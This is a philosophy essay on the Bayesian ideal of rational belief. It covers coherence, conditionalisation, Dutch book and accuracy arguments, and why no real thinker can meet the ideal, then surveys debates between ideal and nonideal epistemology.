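# Ideals of rationality and theories of approximating them

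## What is the Bayesian ideal, and why can no actual thinker meet it?

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief. It treats belief as a matter of degree and uses probability theory to work out how a person's degrees of belief should fit together and how they should change with new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 essay already contained the core ideas, and it is now widely influential in philosophy and the sciences. Its rules are few, but no human being obeys them, partly for mathematical reasons that no amount of care or education could overcome.

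Suppose Ruth, who follows politics closely, thinks the government is 60% likely to win next year's election and a recession is 50% likely to start before then. She gives the government a 30% chance of winning if the recession comes and a 70% chance if it doesn't. Each estimate is sensible on its own, but together they are inconsistent. If a recession is 50% likely, the government's overall chance should be halfway between 30% and 70%, which is 50%, not 60%. Ruth could fix this by lowering the government's overall chance to 50%, cutting the chance of a recession to 25%, or raising the government's chance without a recession to 90%. But her view of the recession rests on her opinions about interest rates, house prices and trade, which bear on many of her other opinions, so any of these changes is likely to make her opinions inconsistent somewhere else.

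### The parts of the ideal

Ruth's 60% is a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Three axioms of probability govern credences. No credence is negative. A proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. So if Ruth has credence 0.3 in an opposition win and 0.1 in a hung parliament, she should have 0.4 in "the opposition wins or there is a hung parliament".

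Credences are coherent if they obey these axioms, or if somebody could add further credences until the whole set obeyed them. The second condition allows a person to have no opinion on some matters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, among others. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent. It concerns combinations of opinions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), evidence might allow a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in some proposition, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its negation. A person who holds 0.61 together with 0.4 is irrational, even though the evidence permits each number alone. Ruth could give the government 0.05 or 0.95 and be coherent either way, and Bayesians disagree about how much more than coherence rationality requires.

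The rule for learning is conditionalisation. When Ruth learns evidence E and nothing else, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E, which is her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E. Suppose she has made the simplest repair and now gives the government 0.5. The middle column below shows her credences in the four combinations, and the right-hand column shows her credences after she learns that a recession has begun.

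| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, government wins | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Recession, government does not win | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| No recession, government wins | 0.35 | 0 |
| No recession, government does not win | 0.15 | 0 |

She sets the probability of whatever the news has ruled out to zero, and multiplies the other probabilities by the same number so that they again sum to 1. This keeps the ratio between the two remaining possibilities at 3 to 7, which is reasonable, since the news of a recession was true in both cases and gave her no reason to favour either.

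Credences also guide choice. The expected utility of an option is the value of its outcome in each possible state of the world, multiplied by the person's credence in that state and added up. The standard rule of decision theory is to choose an option with the highest expected utility. The usual example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), is whether to take an umbrella. Suppose getting soaked has a utility of −10, walking in the rain under an umbrella −2, carrying an umbrella on a dry day −1, and a dry day with free hands 0. If the person's credence in rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−1) = −1.3, and leaving it at home has 0.3 × (−10) = −3, so the person should take it. Leaving it would be better only if their credence in rain were below one ninth.

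People find logical omniscience the hardest part of the ideal to accept. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the axioms require a credence of 1 in it. This is easy to meet for "the government will win or it will not", but it also applies to a logical truth so long that nobody has ever checked it. Ruth may have no credence in that truth, but if she has one, it must be 1.

### Two arguments for coherence

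The older of the two standard arguments for accepting such strict rules is about betting, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and de Finetti in 1937. Assume that a person with a credence of 0.6 in A will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if A is true. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in not-A, she will pay 0.60 for a ticket on not-A. The two tickets cost her 1.20, and exactly one of them will return 1, so she loses 0.20 whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable by the person's own credences but together certain to lose. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead, paying 0.80 in all for a certain return of 1.

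De Finetti proved that if someone's credences violate the probability axioms, some set of bets they consider fair guarantees them a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss if the credences obey the axioms. The argument needs both results, because the threat of a sure loss would be a poor reason to be coherent if coherent people faced it too.

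One obvious reply is that Ruth can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds another from the philosopher Alan Hájek, that incoherent credences also open a person to sure gains if somebody offers the same bets the other way round. Hájek's own answer is to let people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Then a coherent person will also buy both tickets if they are offered at 0.40, and incoherence no longer has any special advantage. Even so, the sure loss is best taken as a sign of a fault that exists before any bet is made. Someone who pays 1.20 for the two tickets has put two different prices on the same thing, a certain return of 1.

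The accuracy argument, which James Joyce put forward in 1998, appeals to closeness to the truth instead of money. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth and to 0 for a falsehood. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between the credences and these values. A person with credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. With 0.5 in each, she would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case. Philosophers say that the coherent pair accuracy-dominates the incoherent one, because it is more accurate whether A is true or false.

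This too holds in general, and for many measures besides the Brier score. If a measure is continuous and "strictly proper", meaning that anyone with coherent credences expects her own to do better than any others, then every incoherent set has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The theorem guarantees only that a better coherent set exists, and the person still has to find it. Moving to the wrong coherent set can make her less accurate. If the person with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A moved to 0.9 and 0.1, and A turned out false, her inaccuracy would rise from 0.52 to 1.62.

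### Why compliance is out of reach

Ruth's four opinions took a minute to repair, but the work grows fast with the number of opinions. Two propositions that are logically independent, so that any mix of true and false is possible, make four combinations. Ten make 1,024, and twenty make more than a million. In general, n propositions make 2ⁿ combinations, and a complete set of credences divides a total of 1 among them. In *Probabilities for AI* (2009), the philosopher John Pollock considers 300 propositions, far too few to describe many real problems. They make about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, while estimates of the number of elementary particles in the universe run from 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵. Igor Douven and Hans Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, start from a psychological estimate that an adult eventually holds about a million pieces of knowledge. If these were all independent, representing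 them would take about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible worlds, though Douven and Rott note that evidence rules out a great many.

Coherence, on the definition above, requires only that Ruth's credences could be extended to a complete set. But she still has to make sure that they could be. The things she is certain of, for example, are coherent only if they can all be true together, and the textbook way to check that is a truth table with 2ⁿ rows. Conditionalisation requires still more, because to be ready for any news she needs credences in combinations of her opinions with all the things she might learn.

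Most propositions have little to do with each other, which reduces the number of credences a thinker has to store. If Ruth treats the election as independent of the weather in Peru, she can multiply two credences instead of storing one for each combination. Artificial intelligence researchers do this with Bayesian networks, which record only the dependencies, though computing with such a network can still be very hard. Pollock objects that a person has to know which things are independent, and that is knowledge about the probabilities she was hoping to avoid. Guessing leads to contradictions, because independence assumptions that each look harmless can be incompatible. In his example, a town's building code allows only commercial buildings to be grey, and only commercial buildings to have several storeys. Suppose a fifth of the buildings are commercial, a tenth are grey and a tenth are multi-storey.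 If colour and height are independent among all buildings, 1% are both grey and multi-storey. If they are independent among commercial buildings, half of those are grey and half are multi-storey, so a quarter of them are both, which is 5% of all the buildings in the town.

The obstacles so far come from limited memory and speed, and one can imagine a reasoner without those limits. Logical omniscience is out of reach for a different reason. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any sentence that has one. But if a sentence has no proof, the search may run forever, and there is no general way to determine when it is safe to stop and assign a credence below 1. Pollock concludes that no possible computation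 could ensure that every necessary truth gets a credence of 1, and this applies to machines as much as to people.

The requirement also conflicts with ordinary judgements about who is being reasonable. Two logic students might each meet an unfamiliar formula that is a logical truth. One has no idea whether it is true and gives it a credence of 0.5, while the other, with no more to go on, is certain of it. Most people would call the first student sensible and the second rash, yet only the second has the credence that coherence requires. A bookmaker who had seen the proof could take money from the first student without risk. That is hard to see as a fault in the student's thinking, which counts against the betting argument as an argument about people. A large question remains about what standard does fit someone who has not yet worked out what logic implies.

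People also break the rules when following them would take almost no effort. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), which describes an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so by the axioms the combined statement cannot be more probable, yet 85% of the students chose it.

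In case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, Tversky and Kahneman gave another group the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When they asked people which statement they would rather bet on to win $10, 56% chose the conjunction. Training helped somewhat, since 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science made it too. Doctors did no better in their own field. Asked about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath as more likely than partial paralysis alone, and an average of 91% broke the conjunction rule over five such problems. The researchers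 asked 62 doctors how they had understood the question, and 60 said they had not taken the single symptom to be the patient's only one.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people's rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. Other psychologists put more weight on how people interpret words like "probable" in conversation, and the error becomes much rarer when the question is how many people out of a hundred fit each description. So the experiment does not prove that people are incapable of following the rule, and many of those who broke it accepted it once they saw it stated. The argument that nobody could meet the ideal rests on the 2ⁿ count and Church's theorem. The Linda experiment adds evidence that people's actual credences are some way short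 of the ideal even in easy cases. Anyone who collects forecasts has to allow for this. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, a paper on pooling the opinions of several judges, describes a problem with simple averaging: human judges are "notoriously incoherent", and the average of incoherent forecasts is usually incoherent as well.

### What to do with an ideal that nobody can meet

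If nobody can be coherent, it seems odd to insist that everybody ought to be. There are broadly three answers to whether philosophers should keep the ideal and what they should add to it or replace it with.

The most conservative response to the fact that no one can meet the Bayesian ideal is to keep the ideal as it is and be more careful about the word "ought". "There ought to be no war" may be true even though no one person can end all wars. It describes how things should be without instructing anyone. Many Bayesians read probabilism in the same way. They can add that statisticians use the ideal unchanged when they program computers to reason as a perfect Bayesian would about some limited problem. A program that imitated human weaknesses would be of no use for that.

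Other Bayesians agree that the ideal should stay but think it is incomplete without an account of better and worse approximations. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* is the fullest defence of this view. In a review, *Settling the Unsettled*, Liz Jackson explains Staffel's position by contrasting two kinds of goods. The runner-up for a dream job gets nothing, but a person who learns half a language can already do a good deal with it. Staffel argues that coherence is like the language, so even people who will never be fully coherent gain from becoming more coherent. For this she needs a way to measure incoherence and reasons to think that less of it is better. Jackson is mainly disappointed that Staffel offers a way of grading thinkers from the outside but declines to draw from it any advice on how they should change their minds.

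The remaining answer is to replace the ideal. A mild version drops only the requirement of certainty about logical truths. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that rational people may have credences below 1 in such truths, and others have followed. A bolder version asks which way of thinking would best serve a reasoner with a given amount of memory and time. If somebody can state, defend and apply such a standard without mentioning a perfect reasoner, the ideal is unnecessary, at least in that area. Defenders of the ideal will reply that we still need it to explain what makes the recommended way of thinking a good one.

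## What is an unattainable ideal for?

In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) concedes that rationality does not absolutely require coherence, but he thinks an ideal that nobody can reach still matters as long as it comes with a way to rank the states that fall short of it by how well they approximate it. He was answering a dilemma that critics often pose to defenders of the Bayesian ideal. If coherence is a requirement on actual people, then everybody is irrational, which is hard to believe, and if it is a requirement only on imaginary perfect reasoners, it has nothing to do with the rest of us. The epistemologists Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga had argued along these lines.

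### Ranking imperfect things

Engineers often use unattainable ideals in this way. A drawing might specify a perfect cylinder 20 millimetres across. No lathe can cut one, because every real part is slightly oval or tapered. But an inspector can measure how far each part departs from the drawing and rank the parts accordingly. The inspector relies on having a way to measure roundness and on rounder parts usually working better.

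Defending coherence in the same way requires both an ordering and the claim that it is better to be closer to the ideal. Zynda supplies an ordering by developing a theory of degrees of belief that includes incoherent ones and working out when one set is more coherent than another. The further claim is the approximation thesis. Marc-Kevin Daoust describes it as a reply Bayesians can give when asked why their ideals matter: people can be nearer to the ideal or further from it, so they should get as near as they can.

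The thesis can fail even for machine parts. If the hole is slightly too narrow, the shaft that best matches the drawing may be the one that jams. This is a second-best problem, in which one condition of the optimum can't be met and meeting the others is no longer best. Daoust argues in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* that the economists' model of such problems also applies to beliefs.

David Christensen defends the ideal by treating coherence as a value to promote, without a duty to attain it. A city can value having no road deaths and redesign its junctions to reduce them, even though it will never have a year without one. On this view, people who are incoherent fall short of a value but have not broken a rule. Everyone can be incoherent without being a disgrace, so the first half of the dilemma loses its force.

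The difficulty is that coherence competes with other values. Ruth could spend every weekend reconciling her opinions about interest rates with those about house prices, but she would probably do better to see her friends. Saying that coherence is valuable doesn't settle how much of her time it is worth, or what she gains by becoming more coherent without becoming fully coherent, though Staffel and Glauber De Bona have proved that some ways of reducing incoherence always bring a gain.

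### One "ought", with different things held fixed

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the ideal by examining how the word "ought" works. It draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's view that a sentence with "ought" depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on a set of facts the speaker treats as fixed. On this view, a person ought to do something if she does it in all the best possibilities those facts leave open.

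In Carr's example, Kerry's library books are due by 6:00 p.m., so she ought to return them by then. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away. Given that, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true, even though they give different times for returning the same books. In both cases, the possibilities are ranked by the library's rules. But the second claim also takes her distance from the library as fixed, which excludes the highest-ranked possibilities, those in which she returns the books on time.

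Carr thinks that "ought" works the same way for beliefs. People ought to conditionalise, and so never lose any of their evidence. But people who have forgotten some of it ought to have credences that fit what they remember. Nonideal epistemology treats some cognitive limits as fixed, but ideal epistemology treats none that way. Since both use the same ranking, Carr can reject the charge that Bayesians use "rationality" to mean something other than ordinary rationality.

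The library example also helps answer the charge that an ideal nobody meets is pointless. A library has rules for people with overdue books: they must pay the fine, and if they don't, they must answer when the collections agency calls. Carr suggests that rationality has fallback rules too. In her deliberately oversimplified version, the top rule is to start from reasonable credences and conditionalise. Under the fallback rule, someone who started from unreasonable credences should depart from conditionalisation and move to the credences that a reasonable starting point would have led to, given all her evidence.

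Carr's view here differs from Zynda's more than it may first appear. The person with the bad start could fully obey one of the ideal rules by conditionalising on what she learns, but under Carr's fallback rule she should not. So following the fallback rules is not just a matter of obeying as much of the ideal as possible. Carr warns early on that minimising distance from the ideal may not always be an improvement, and the library example supports this. Someone who returns a book ten minutes late and refuses to pay the fine has come closer to returning it on time than someone who returns it the next day and pays, but a librarian may well prefer the second borrower.

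If philosophers may ignore every human limit, one might ask why they require only logical omniscience and not knowledge of everything. Carr's main answer is that a requirement to believe all truths makes no sense. Suppose it will rain tomorrow and you are unsure whether it will. Both facts are true, but if you came to believe both, you would no longer be unsure, and your belief that you are unsure would be false. She adds that on a common view rationality depends only on what is inside a person's mind, while knowing everything depends on the world outside it.

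### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The best-known objection to an unattainable ideal is that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. People cannot be fully coherent, for the mathematical reasons that Pollock and others give, so it seems false that they ought to be.

Carr tests the principle that "ought" implies "can" on people with somatoparaphrenia, a delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. When shown proof that an arm is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about whose it is. They cannot believe the truth, at least in any ordinary sense, yet their belief is clearly irrational. So if the principle holds for beliefs, it must use a loose sense of "can". Carr points out that these patients do have the concepts needed to think "this is my arm".

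That deals with the strict version of the principle, but the objection to the ideal remains, because nobody can be fully coherent even in the loose sense. A defender of the ideal has to say, as Carr does, that the ideal "ought" implies little more than that some conceivable being could do what it requires. It then resembles the "ought" in "there ought to be no war". The objector can accept that such sentences are true and still doubt that they are much help in deciding what to think.

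Some defenders of ideal epistemology accept the principle that "ought" implies "can". *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology* (McKenna and Dunne 2025) introduces a collection in which Mona Simion argues that epistemologists should work on ideal theory and leave the study of how people form beliefs to psychologists and sociologists. Because she accepts the principle, however, she allows the findings of those sciences to limit what people ought to believe. An ideal limited in this way cannot include certainty about every logical truth, so Simion's position does not support the Bayesian one, although both are called ideal epistemology.

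Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, makes the objection more practical by asking "How should I reason?" Ideal theorists usually answer that people should work out how a perfect reasoner would do it and come as close as they can. Karlan replies that people know in advance that this will go badly. Often they will be unable to apply the ideal rule at all, and will end up with no answer when a rougher method would have given them a fairly good one. He also appeals to the idea that people should do what an ideal adviser would tell them to do. An adviser who knew their limits would hardly recommend a method that was going to fail. Charles Mills raised a similar complaint about political philosophy, which McKenna and Dunne apply to belief: the fact that people would behave in a certain way in an ideal world does not show that they should behave that way in this one.

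Karlan does see the attraction of the ideal. People want to be right for good reasons, not just to be right. Similarly, a beginner may win a fighting game by hitting buttons at random, but nobody prepares for a tournament by practising that.

His argument works against anyone who recommends imitating a perfect reasoner's calculations, but it is less effective against the approximation thesis, which is about the opinions a person ends up with. Suppose Ruth tries to work out a complete set of credences for twenty political questions and gives up after a month with nothing settled. Her neighbour averages the latest polls, makes sure that the numbers for each question add up to 100%, and finishes in a morning. On the approximation thesis, he has done better than Ruth because his opinions are much closer to coherence, even though his method looks nothing like that of a perfect Bayesian.

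So the ideal can still be used to judge results, but it no longer answers Karlan's question. The definition of coherence gives people little help in discovering that averaging the polls is a good method. Jackson was disappointed with Staffel's book for a similar reason. Karlan calls his own argument a sketch, and he accepts that nonideal epistemologists will eventually have to answer Carr, who doubts that they can avoid being arbitrary.

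### Two mountains

Carr raises these doubts in response to an argument that the economist Amartya Sen made about theories of justice. A hiker can compare the heights of two mountains in front of her without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Similarly, if people only need to compare imperfect ways of thinking, it is unclear why anyone should study the perfect one. The political philosopher David Wiens makes a related argument that ideal theories are uninformative for choosing principles to rank feasible options, though he leaves open that they may be informative for other purposes.

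How well the comparison fits depends on what one is measuring. Surveyors measure height from sea level, not from Everest. Incoherence can be measured by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee. A person with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A can lose 0.20 for certain, and a person with 0.55 in each can lose 0.10. Coherence is the zero on this scale, so it is more like sea level than like Everest, and nobody could use the scale without knowing what coherence is. Sen's point holds much better for accuracy, since one can compare two weather forecasters using only their forecasts and a record of the weather.

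Carr's own answer is that the top of the ranking has a special status. She calls a way of evaluating beliefs "normatively robust" if it is neither conventional nor seriously context-sensitive. A convention, such as driving on the left, is a regularity that helps people coordinate, though another regularity would have worked as well. An evaluation is seriously context-sensitive if it depends on something the context must supply, such as which limits to treat as fixed, and there is no single right way to supply it. Carr argues that only evaluations by the ideal are robust, and she finds five places where the others depend on convention or context.

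Her argument begins with an account, taken largely from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, of why people call each other rational or irrational. On this account, they do it to spread reliable ways of forming beliefs, so that they can trust what others tell them. This works only if they share standards. Suppose you need to see 19 quokkas, all with black noses, before you are 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, and your friend needs to see 23. There may be no fact about which threshold is better, but a community that wants to pool its information has to settle on one.

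Carr next imagines a mathematician, Fictional Lagrange, who looks at the basic axioms of arithmetic and immediately infers that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The theorem follows from the axioms, so his inference cannot lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would still say he had made a lucky guess. Carr's explanation, again from Dogramaci, is that people can learn and check only a few rules of inference, so they agree on a small set and disapprove of the rest. Other sets of the same size and power would have served equally well. Large and complicated sets are also harder for a whole population to agree on, which is her third source of convention.

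The fictional Lagrange is also the best support for Carr's warning that the second-best state need not be the one nearest to the ideal. An ideal reasoner would be certain of the theorem, so Lagrange's leap brings him closer to the ideal, but ordinary standards forbid it. In this case, the nonideal rules are stricter than the ideal ones.

Carr's last two sources concern the limits that people treat as fixed. We excuse slow calculation and limited memory, but not bias, delusion or overrating our own driving. She finds no good basis for this distinction. Some of the faults we criticise are as universal as the ones we excuse, and practice can improve memory and logic as well as reduce bias. We also ignore differences between individuals' abilities, which we take into account in ethics. Jeff Bezos may have a duty to give away $123 billion, and the rest of us have no such duty because we can't,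 but we make no special allowance for a committed conspiracy theorist who is unable to reason well.

One problem with using all this to defend the ideal is that the quokka example has little to do with human limits. Two perfect Bayesians who started with different credences could also need 19 and 23 sightings, and if that kind of tie makes a standard conventional, part of the ideal is conventional too. Carr comes close to admitting this in a note, where she allows that objective Bayesianism, which tightly constrains a person's starting credences, might fall partly on the nonideal side. Only logic and coherence remain free of convention, and they settle very little about what Ruth should think of the government's chances.

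The other problem is that the answer does not help the hiker. Even if the summit is a matter of objective fact and everything below it is partly convention, she still wants to compare the two mountains in front of her, and in Carr's view she cannot do that by measuring how far each is from the summit. Carr gives the ideal a more theoretical use, which is a respectable reason to study it but a different one from Zynda's. The ideal shows what is fundamentally good about good thinking, and Carr wants to combine it with psychology and facts about our conventions to build a full theory of ordinary rationality.

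In *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a direct reply to Carr, Daoust disputes even the theoretical use of ideals. He argues that anyone who wants robust norms has to check whether the main results of idealised epistemology also hold in other settings, and that we can't understand the fundamental nature of epistemic norms without the frameworks of nonideal epistemology. Good examples support him. A perfect reasoner doesn't need to check her arithmetic, so we can't learn when to check from a theory of perfect reasoners. As Schwarz notes in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, people who sometimes make mistakes with a restaurant bill should sometimes recheck it, which would waste an ideal agent's time.

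### Which limits count

The most detailed reply to Carr comes from David Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*. Bounded rationality is the study of how people should think given their limited abilities and the time and effort that thinking takes. Thorstad compares thinking with physical action. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could walk that far. He thinks the same goes for long calculations. He contrasts this view with Ralph Wedgwood's picture of rational credences as those of an angel inside the thinker's head, who knows all her mental states and does every calculation for her. The angel is a version of what philosophers call an ideal counterpart, an imagined thinker with the same evidence and no cognitive limits.

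On convention, Thorstad replies that Carr mistakenly attributes a feature of Dogramaci's theory to bounded rationality. One could equally hold that people should think in whatever way best promotes the accuracy of their own beliefs, given their limits, a view that doesn't involve coordinating with anybody. He also thinks bounded rationality and Dogramaci's theory fit together badly. Bounded rationality takes account of individual ability, so someone who can think longer and harder may have reason to do so, while Carr reads Dogramaci as making no such allowances. It also often takes a laboratory study to find out which mental shortcut a person has used, so shortcuts are a poor subject for rules that neighbours are supposed to enforce.

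The quokka case is still a problem, because which rule has the highest expected accuracy depends on what one expects quokkas to be like. Thorstad's best answer is probably one he gives elsewhere in the paper for other reasons. He judges a way of thinking by how well it performs across the environment where people use it. By that standard, whether 19 sightings are enough is partly a factual question, because it depends on how much animals of one species actually vary.

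In a more constructive reply to Carr's challenge about limits, Thorstad proposes that the limits that count are those of a person's fixed cognitive architecture, the parts of the mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. This architecture includes the capacity of working memory but not the beliefs currently in it. Limits on processing speed, storage and computing power are architectural, so they lower the standard. Unreliable shortcuts and delusional reasoning do not lower it, because they are processes that run on the architecture, and a person with the same architecture could have run better ones. Nor does overconfidence, which is an attitude that results from such processes.

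A person is not at fault for having a limited working memory, but under Thorstad's proposal she has no excuse for forgetting her partner's birthday. He finds implicit bias harder to classify, partly because psychologists disagree about what it is. He admits that he cannot draw a perfectly sharp line between what is excusable and what is not, and compares the case with ignorance. Most philosophers think that some ignorance is culpable and some is not, even though they disagree about the boundary.

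This seems an improvement on Carr's suggestion that the line could go anywhere, because cognitive scientists have reasons for drawing it that have nothing to do with whom we want to criticise. But it gives odd results in some of Carr's cases. Thorstad counts delusional reasoning as a poor choice of process because he thinks our architecture allows better ones. A patient with somatoparaphrenia has a brain lesion, and their architecture probably doesn't allow better reasoning about the arm. If the lesion counts as part of the architecture, the delusion becomes rational for them. Otherwise, Thorstad needs to explain why brain damage is different from an ordinary limit of the brain. He says that the relevant facts concern the individual's own architecture, and that the idea needs more work.

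Thorstad defends his proposal partly by pointing out that people cannot change their architecture at the moment of choice. But they can't correct an inflated opinion of their driving at that moment either, and over a few months they can both make that opinion more accurate and get better at mental arithmetic. He needs to distinguish a capacity from its use. This distinction is easier to see in computers than in people, because practice changes both people's capacities and how they use them.

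### Standards and pictures of perfection

Some ideals are attainable. Pasnau (2013), in *Epistemology Idealized*, argues that for most of its history epistemology was about the best state that human beings could hope to attain, "for beings such as us, in a world such as ours". He uses this to explain puzzles in Aristotle and Descartes. Aristotle held that unqualified knowledge requires a proof from necessary principles that explain why the conclusion is true, yet no example in his own writings meets all his requirements. Descartes thought that even a geometer lacks *scientia*, the highest kind of knowledge, if he is an atheist, yet he also thought it would be insane to doubt that there is a world. In Pasnau's view, both were describing what to aim for rather than defining ordinary knowledge, and neither expected people to give up every belief that fell short.

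In Pasnau's method, the philosopher first describes the human ideal and then asks how much of it one may reasonably expect from ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. One example is the question of whether people may trust their eyes without being able to show that eyes are reliable. If even an ideally placed human being could not show this without arguing in a circle, it would be absurd to require it of everyone else.

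This kind of ideal is compatible with "ought implies can", but Bayesianism fits it poorly. Pasnau suggests that Bayesians follow Aristotle and Descartes in describing an ideal without supposing that anyone can readily put it into practice. Yet full coherence is beyond any human being, even in the best circumstances. By Pasnau's definition, the human ideal must therefore be something less than full coherence, and one would have to study human minds to find out what.

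Thorstad objects to Pasnau's whole approach. He distinguishes a picture of a perfect state, which he calls a p-ideal, from a normative standard, which is a rule for judging particular beliefs or ways of thinking. For example, "Use the most reliable method available to you" is a normative standard. One can apply it without first describing perfection, by looking at the person's architecture and environment and working out which of the available methods is most reliable.

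In his example, the evidence makes a distant tree 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. People in such situations tend to match the probabilities, answering "pine" about 70% of the time and "birch" about 30%. Matching is less accurate than always answering "pine": it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, instead of 70%. But people would match if they answered by recalling one similar case, and 70% of the cases in memory were pines. When time is short or searching memory takes a lot of effort, a single quick sample may be the best use of a limited mind, as researchers in resource-rational analysis have argued.

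It would be hard to conclude from a description of perfection that one sample may be enough. Given enough time, people can go through most of what they remember, so the best attainable state presumably involves doing that, and taking one sample is about as far from it as possible. Explaining why one sample may be enough requires considering the time and effort of taking more and the accuracy they would add, and the description of the perfect state then adds nothing to the explanation.

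The argument is good against Pasnau but does less damage to Carr. Carr ranks possibilities while holding certain facts fixed, and Thorstad applies a standard while holding the thinker's cognitive architecture fixed. The two approaches are nearly the same, and the ideal "ought" is the result of holding nothing about the thinker's mind fixed. They disagree about whether there is one correct way to fill in the details for limited people. If Thorstad is right that there is, the verdicts at the top of Carr's ranking lose their special status, because those lower down are just as objective.

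Whether a standard makes the Bayesian ideal unnecessary depends on the standard. "Be as coherent as you can" does not, because one has to know what coherence is to apply it. A more interesting standard, which Thorstad takes from the psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues, is to maximise expected utility within the limits of the thinker's cognitive architecture and the task. This doesn't require the thinker to be a perfect Bayesian, but somebody has to work out the expected utility of each way of thinking, which requires coherent probabilities. The person judging the thinker therefore has to do some of the reasoning that a perfect Bayesian would do. Thorstad does not claim to have shown that philosophers can do without ideals, and he is willing to call a standard another kind of ideal.

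### A standard for limited people that few people meet

A theory built around human limits may still set a standard that many people fail to meet. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) aims to show that many apparent biases come from sensible ways of inquiring, but he defends a maximising standard. A way of inquiring is right only if it is the best available on the person's evidence, taking into account everything of value, and rational only if she also adopts it for the right reasons.

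In a *Syndicate* symposium on the book, Z Quanbeck points out that hardly anyone does this. Starting from a rough figure and adjusting it may be an efficient way to estimate a quantity, but someone estimating something about a celebrity's love life could have spent the time finding out how to do more good in the world. By Thorstad's standard she seems irrational, and so do most people most of the time. Quanbeck recommends recognising several kinds of rationality, so that she can be rational in the pursuit of truth even if she has picked a silly question.

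Thorstad rejects the suggestion. He doubts that finding the option best supported by one kind of reason is any easier than finding the one best supported by all of them, and he thinks that separate kinds of rationality would require sacrifices of their own. For example, he does not want epistemic rationality to require him to read philosophy while brushing his teeth, as Derek Parfit did. In reply to the main charge, he says that every maximising theory has this problem, as do theories on which the evidence permits exactly one of infinitely many credences. He adds that people who miss the best option can still find good ones, and that one could treat rationality itself as a matter of degree.

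This is much the same defence that Zynda gave of coherence. Few people meet the standard, but we can still use it to rank the ways of falling short. Thorstad and his fellow critics therefore can't object to the Bayesian ideal just because everyone falls short of it. They can point out that the failures differ in kind. The best way for Ruth to spend an hour on her election forecast is something she can do, and might even do by luck without knowing it, whereas she couldn't form a complete set of credences in three hundred propositions even by luck.

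## How is incoherence measured, and is less of it better?

The approximation thesis needs a measure of incoherence and a reason to think that less incoherence is better. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several measures, which do not always rank people's incoherence in the same order. The measures are easiest to compare on a single case, and most of them can be applied to the person with a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A.

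### Measuring the gap

Zynda, who compared coherence to a perfect cylinder, ranked incoherent people without using numbers. He looked for coherent parts within an incoherent whole, and counted people as more coherent if more of their beliefs fit together. This ranking ignores the size of a mistake. The person with 0.6 and 0.6 has two credences that are each fine alone but incoherent together. The same is true of someone with 0.51 and 0.51, or 0.99 and 0.99, so all three rank equally. Someone with a thousand opinions, each very slightly out of line with the others, would rank badly even though tiny changes would make the whole set coherent. Zynda recognized this. He thought that numerical closeness to a coherent set was a different kind of comparison, and that both kinds were worth developing.

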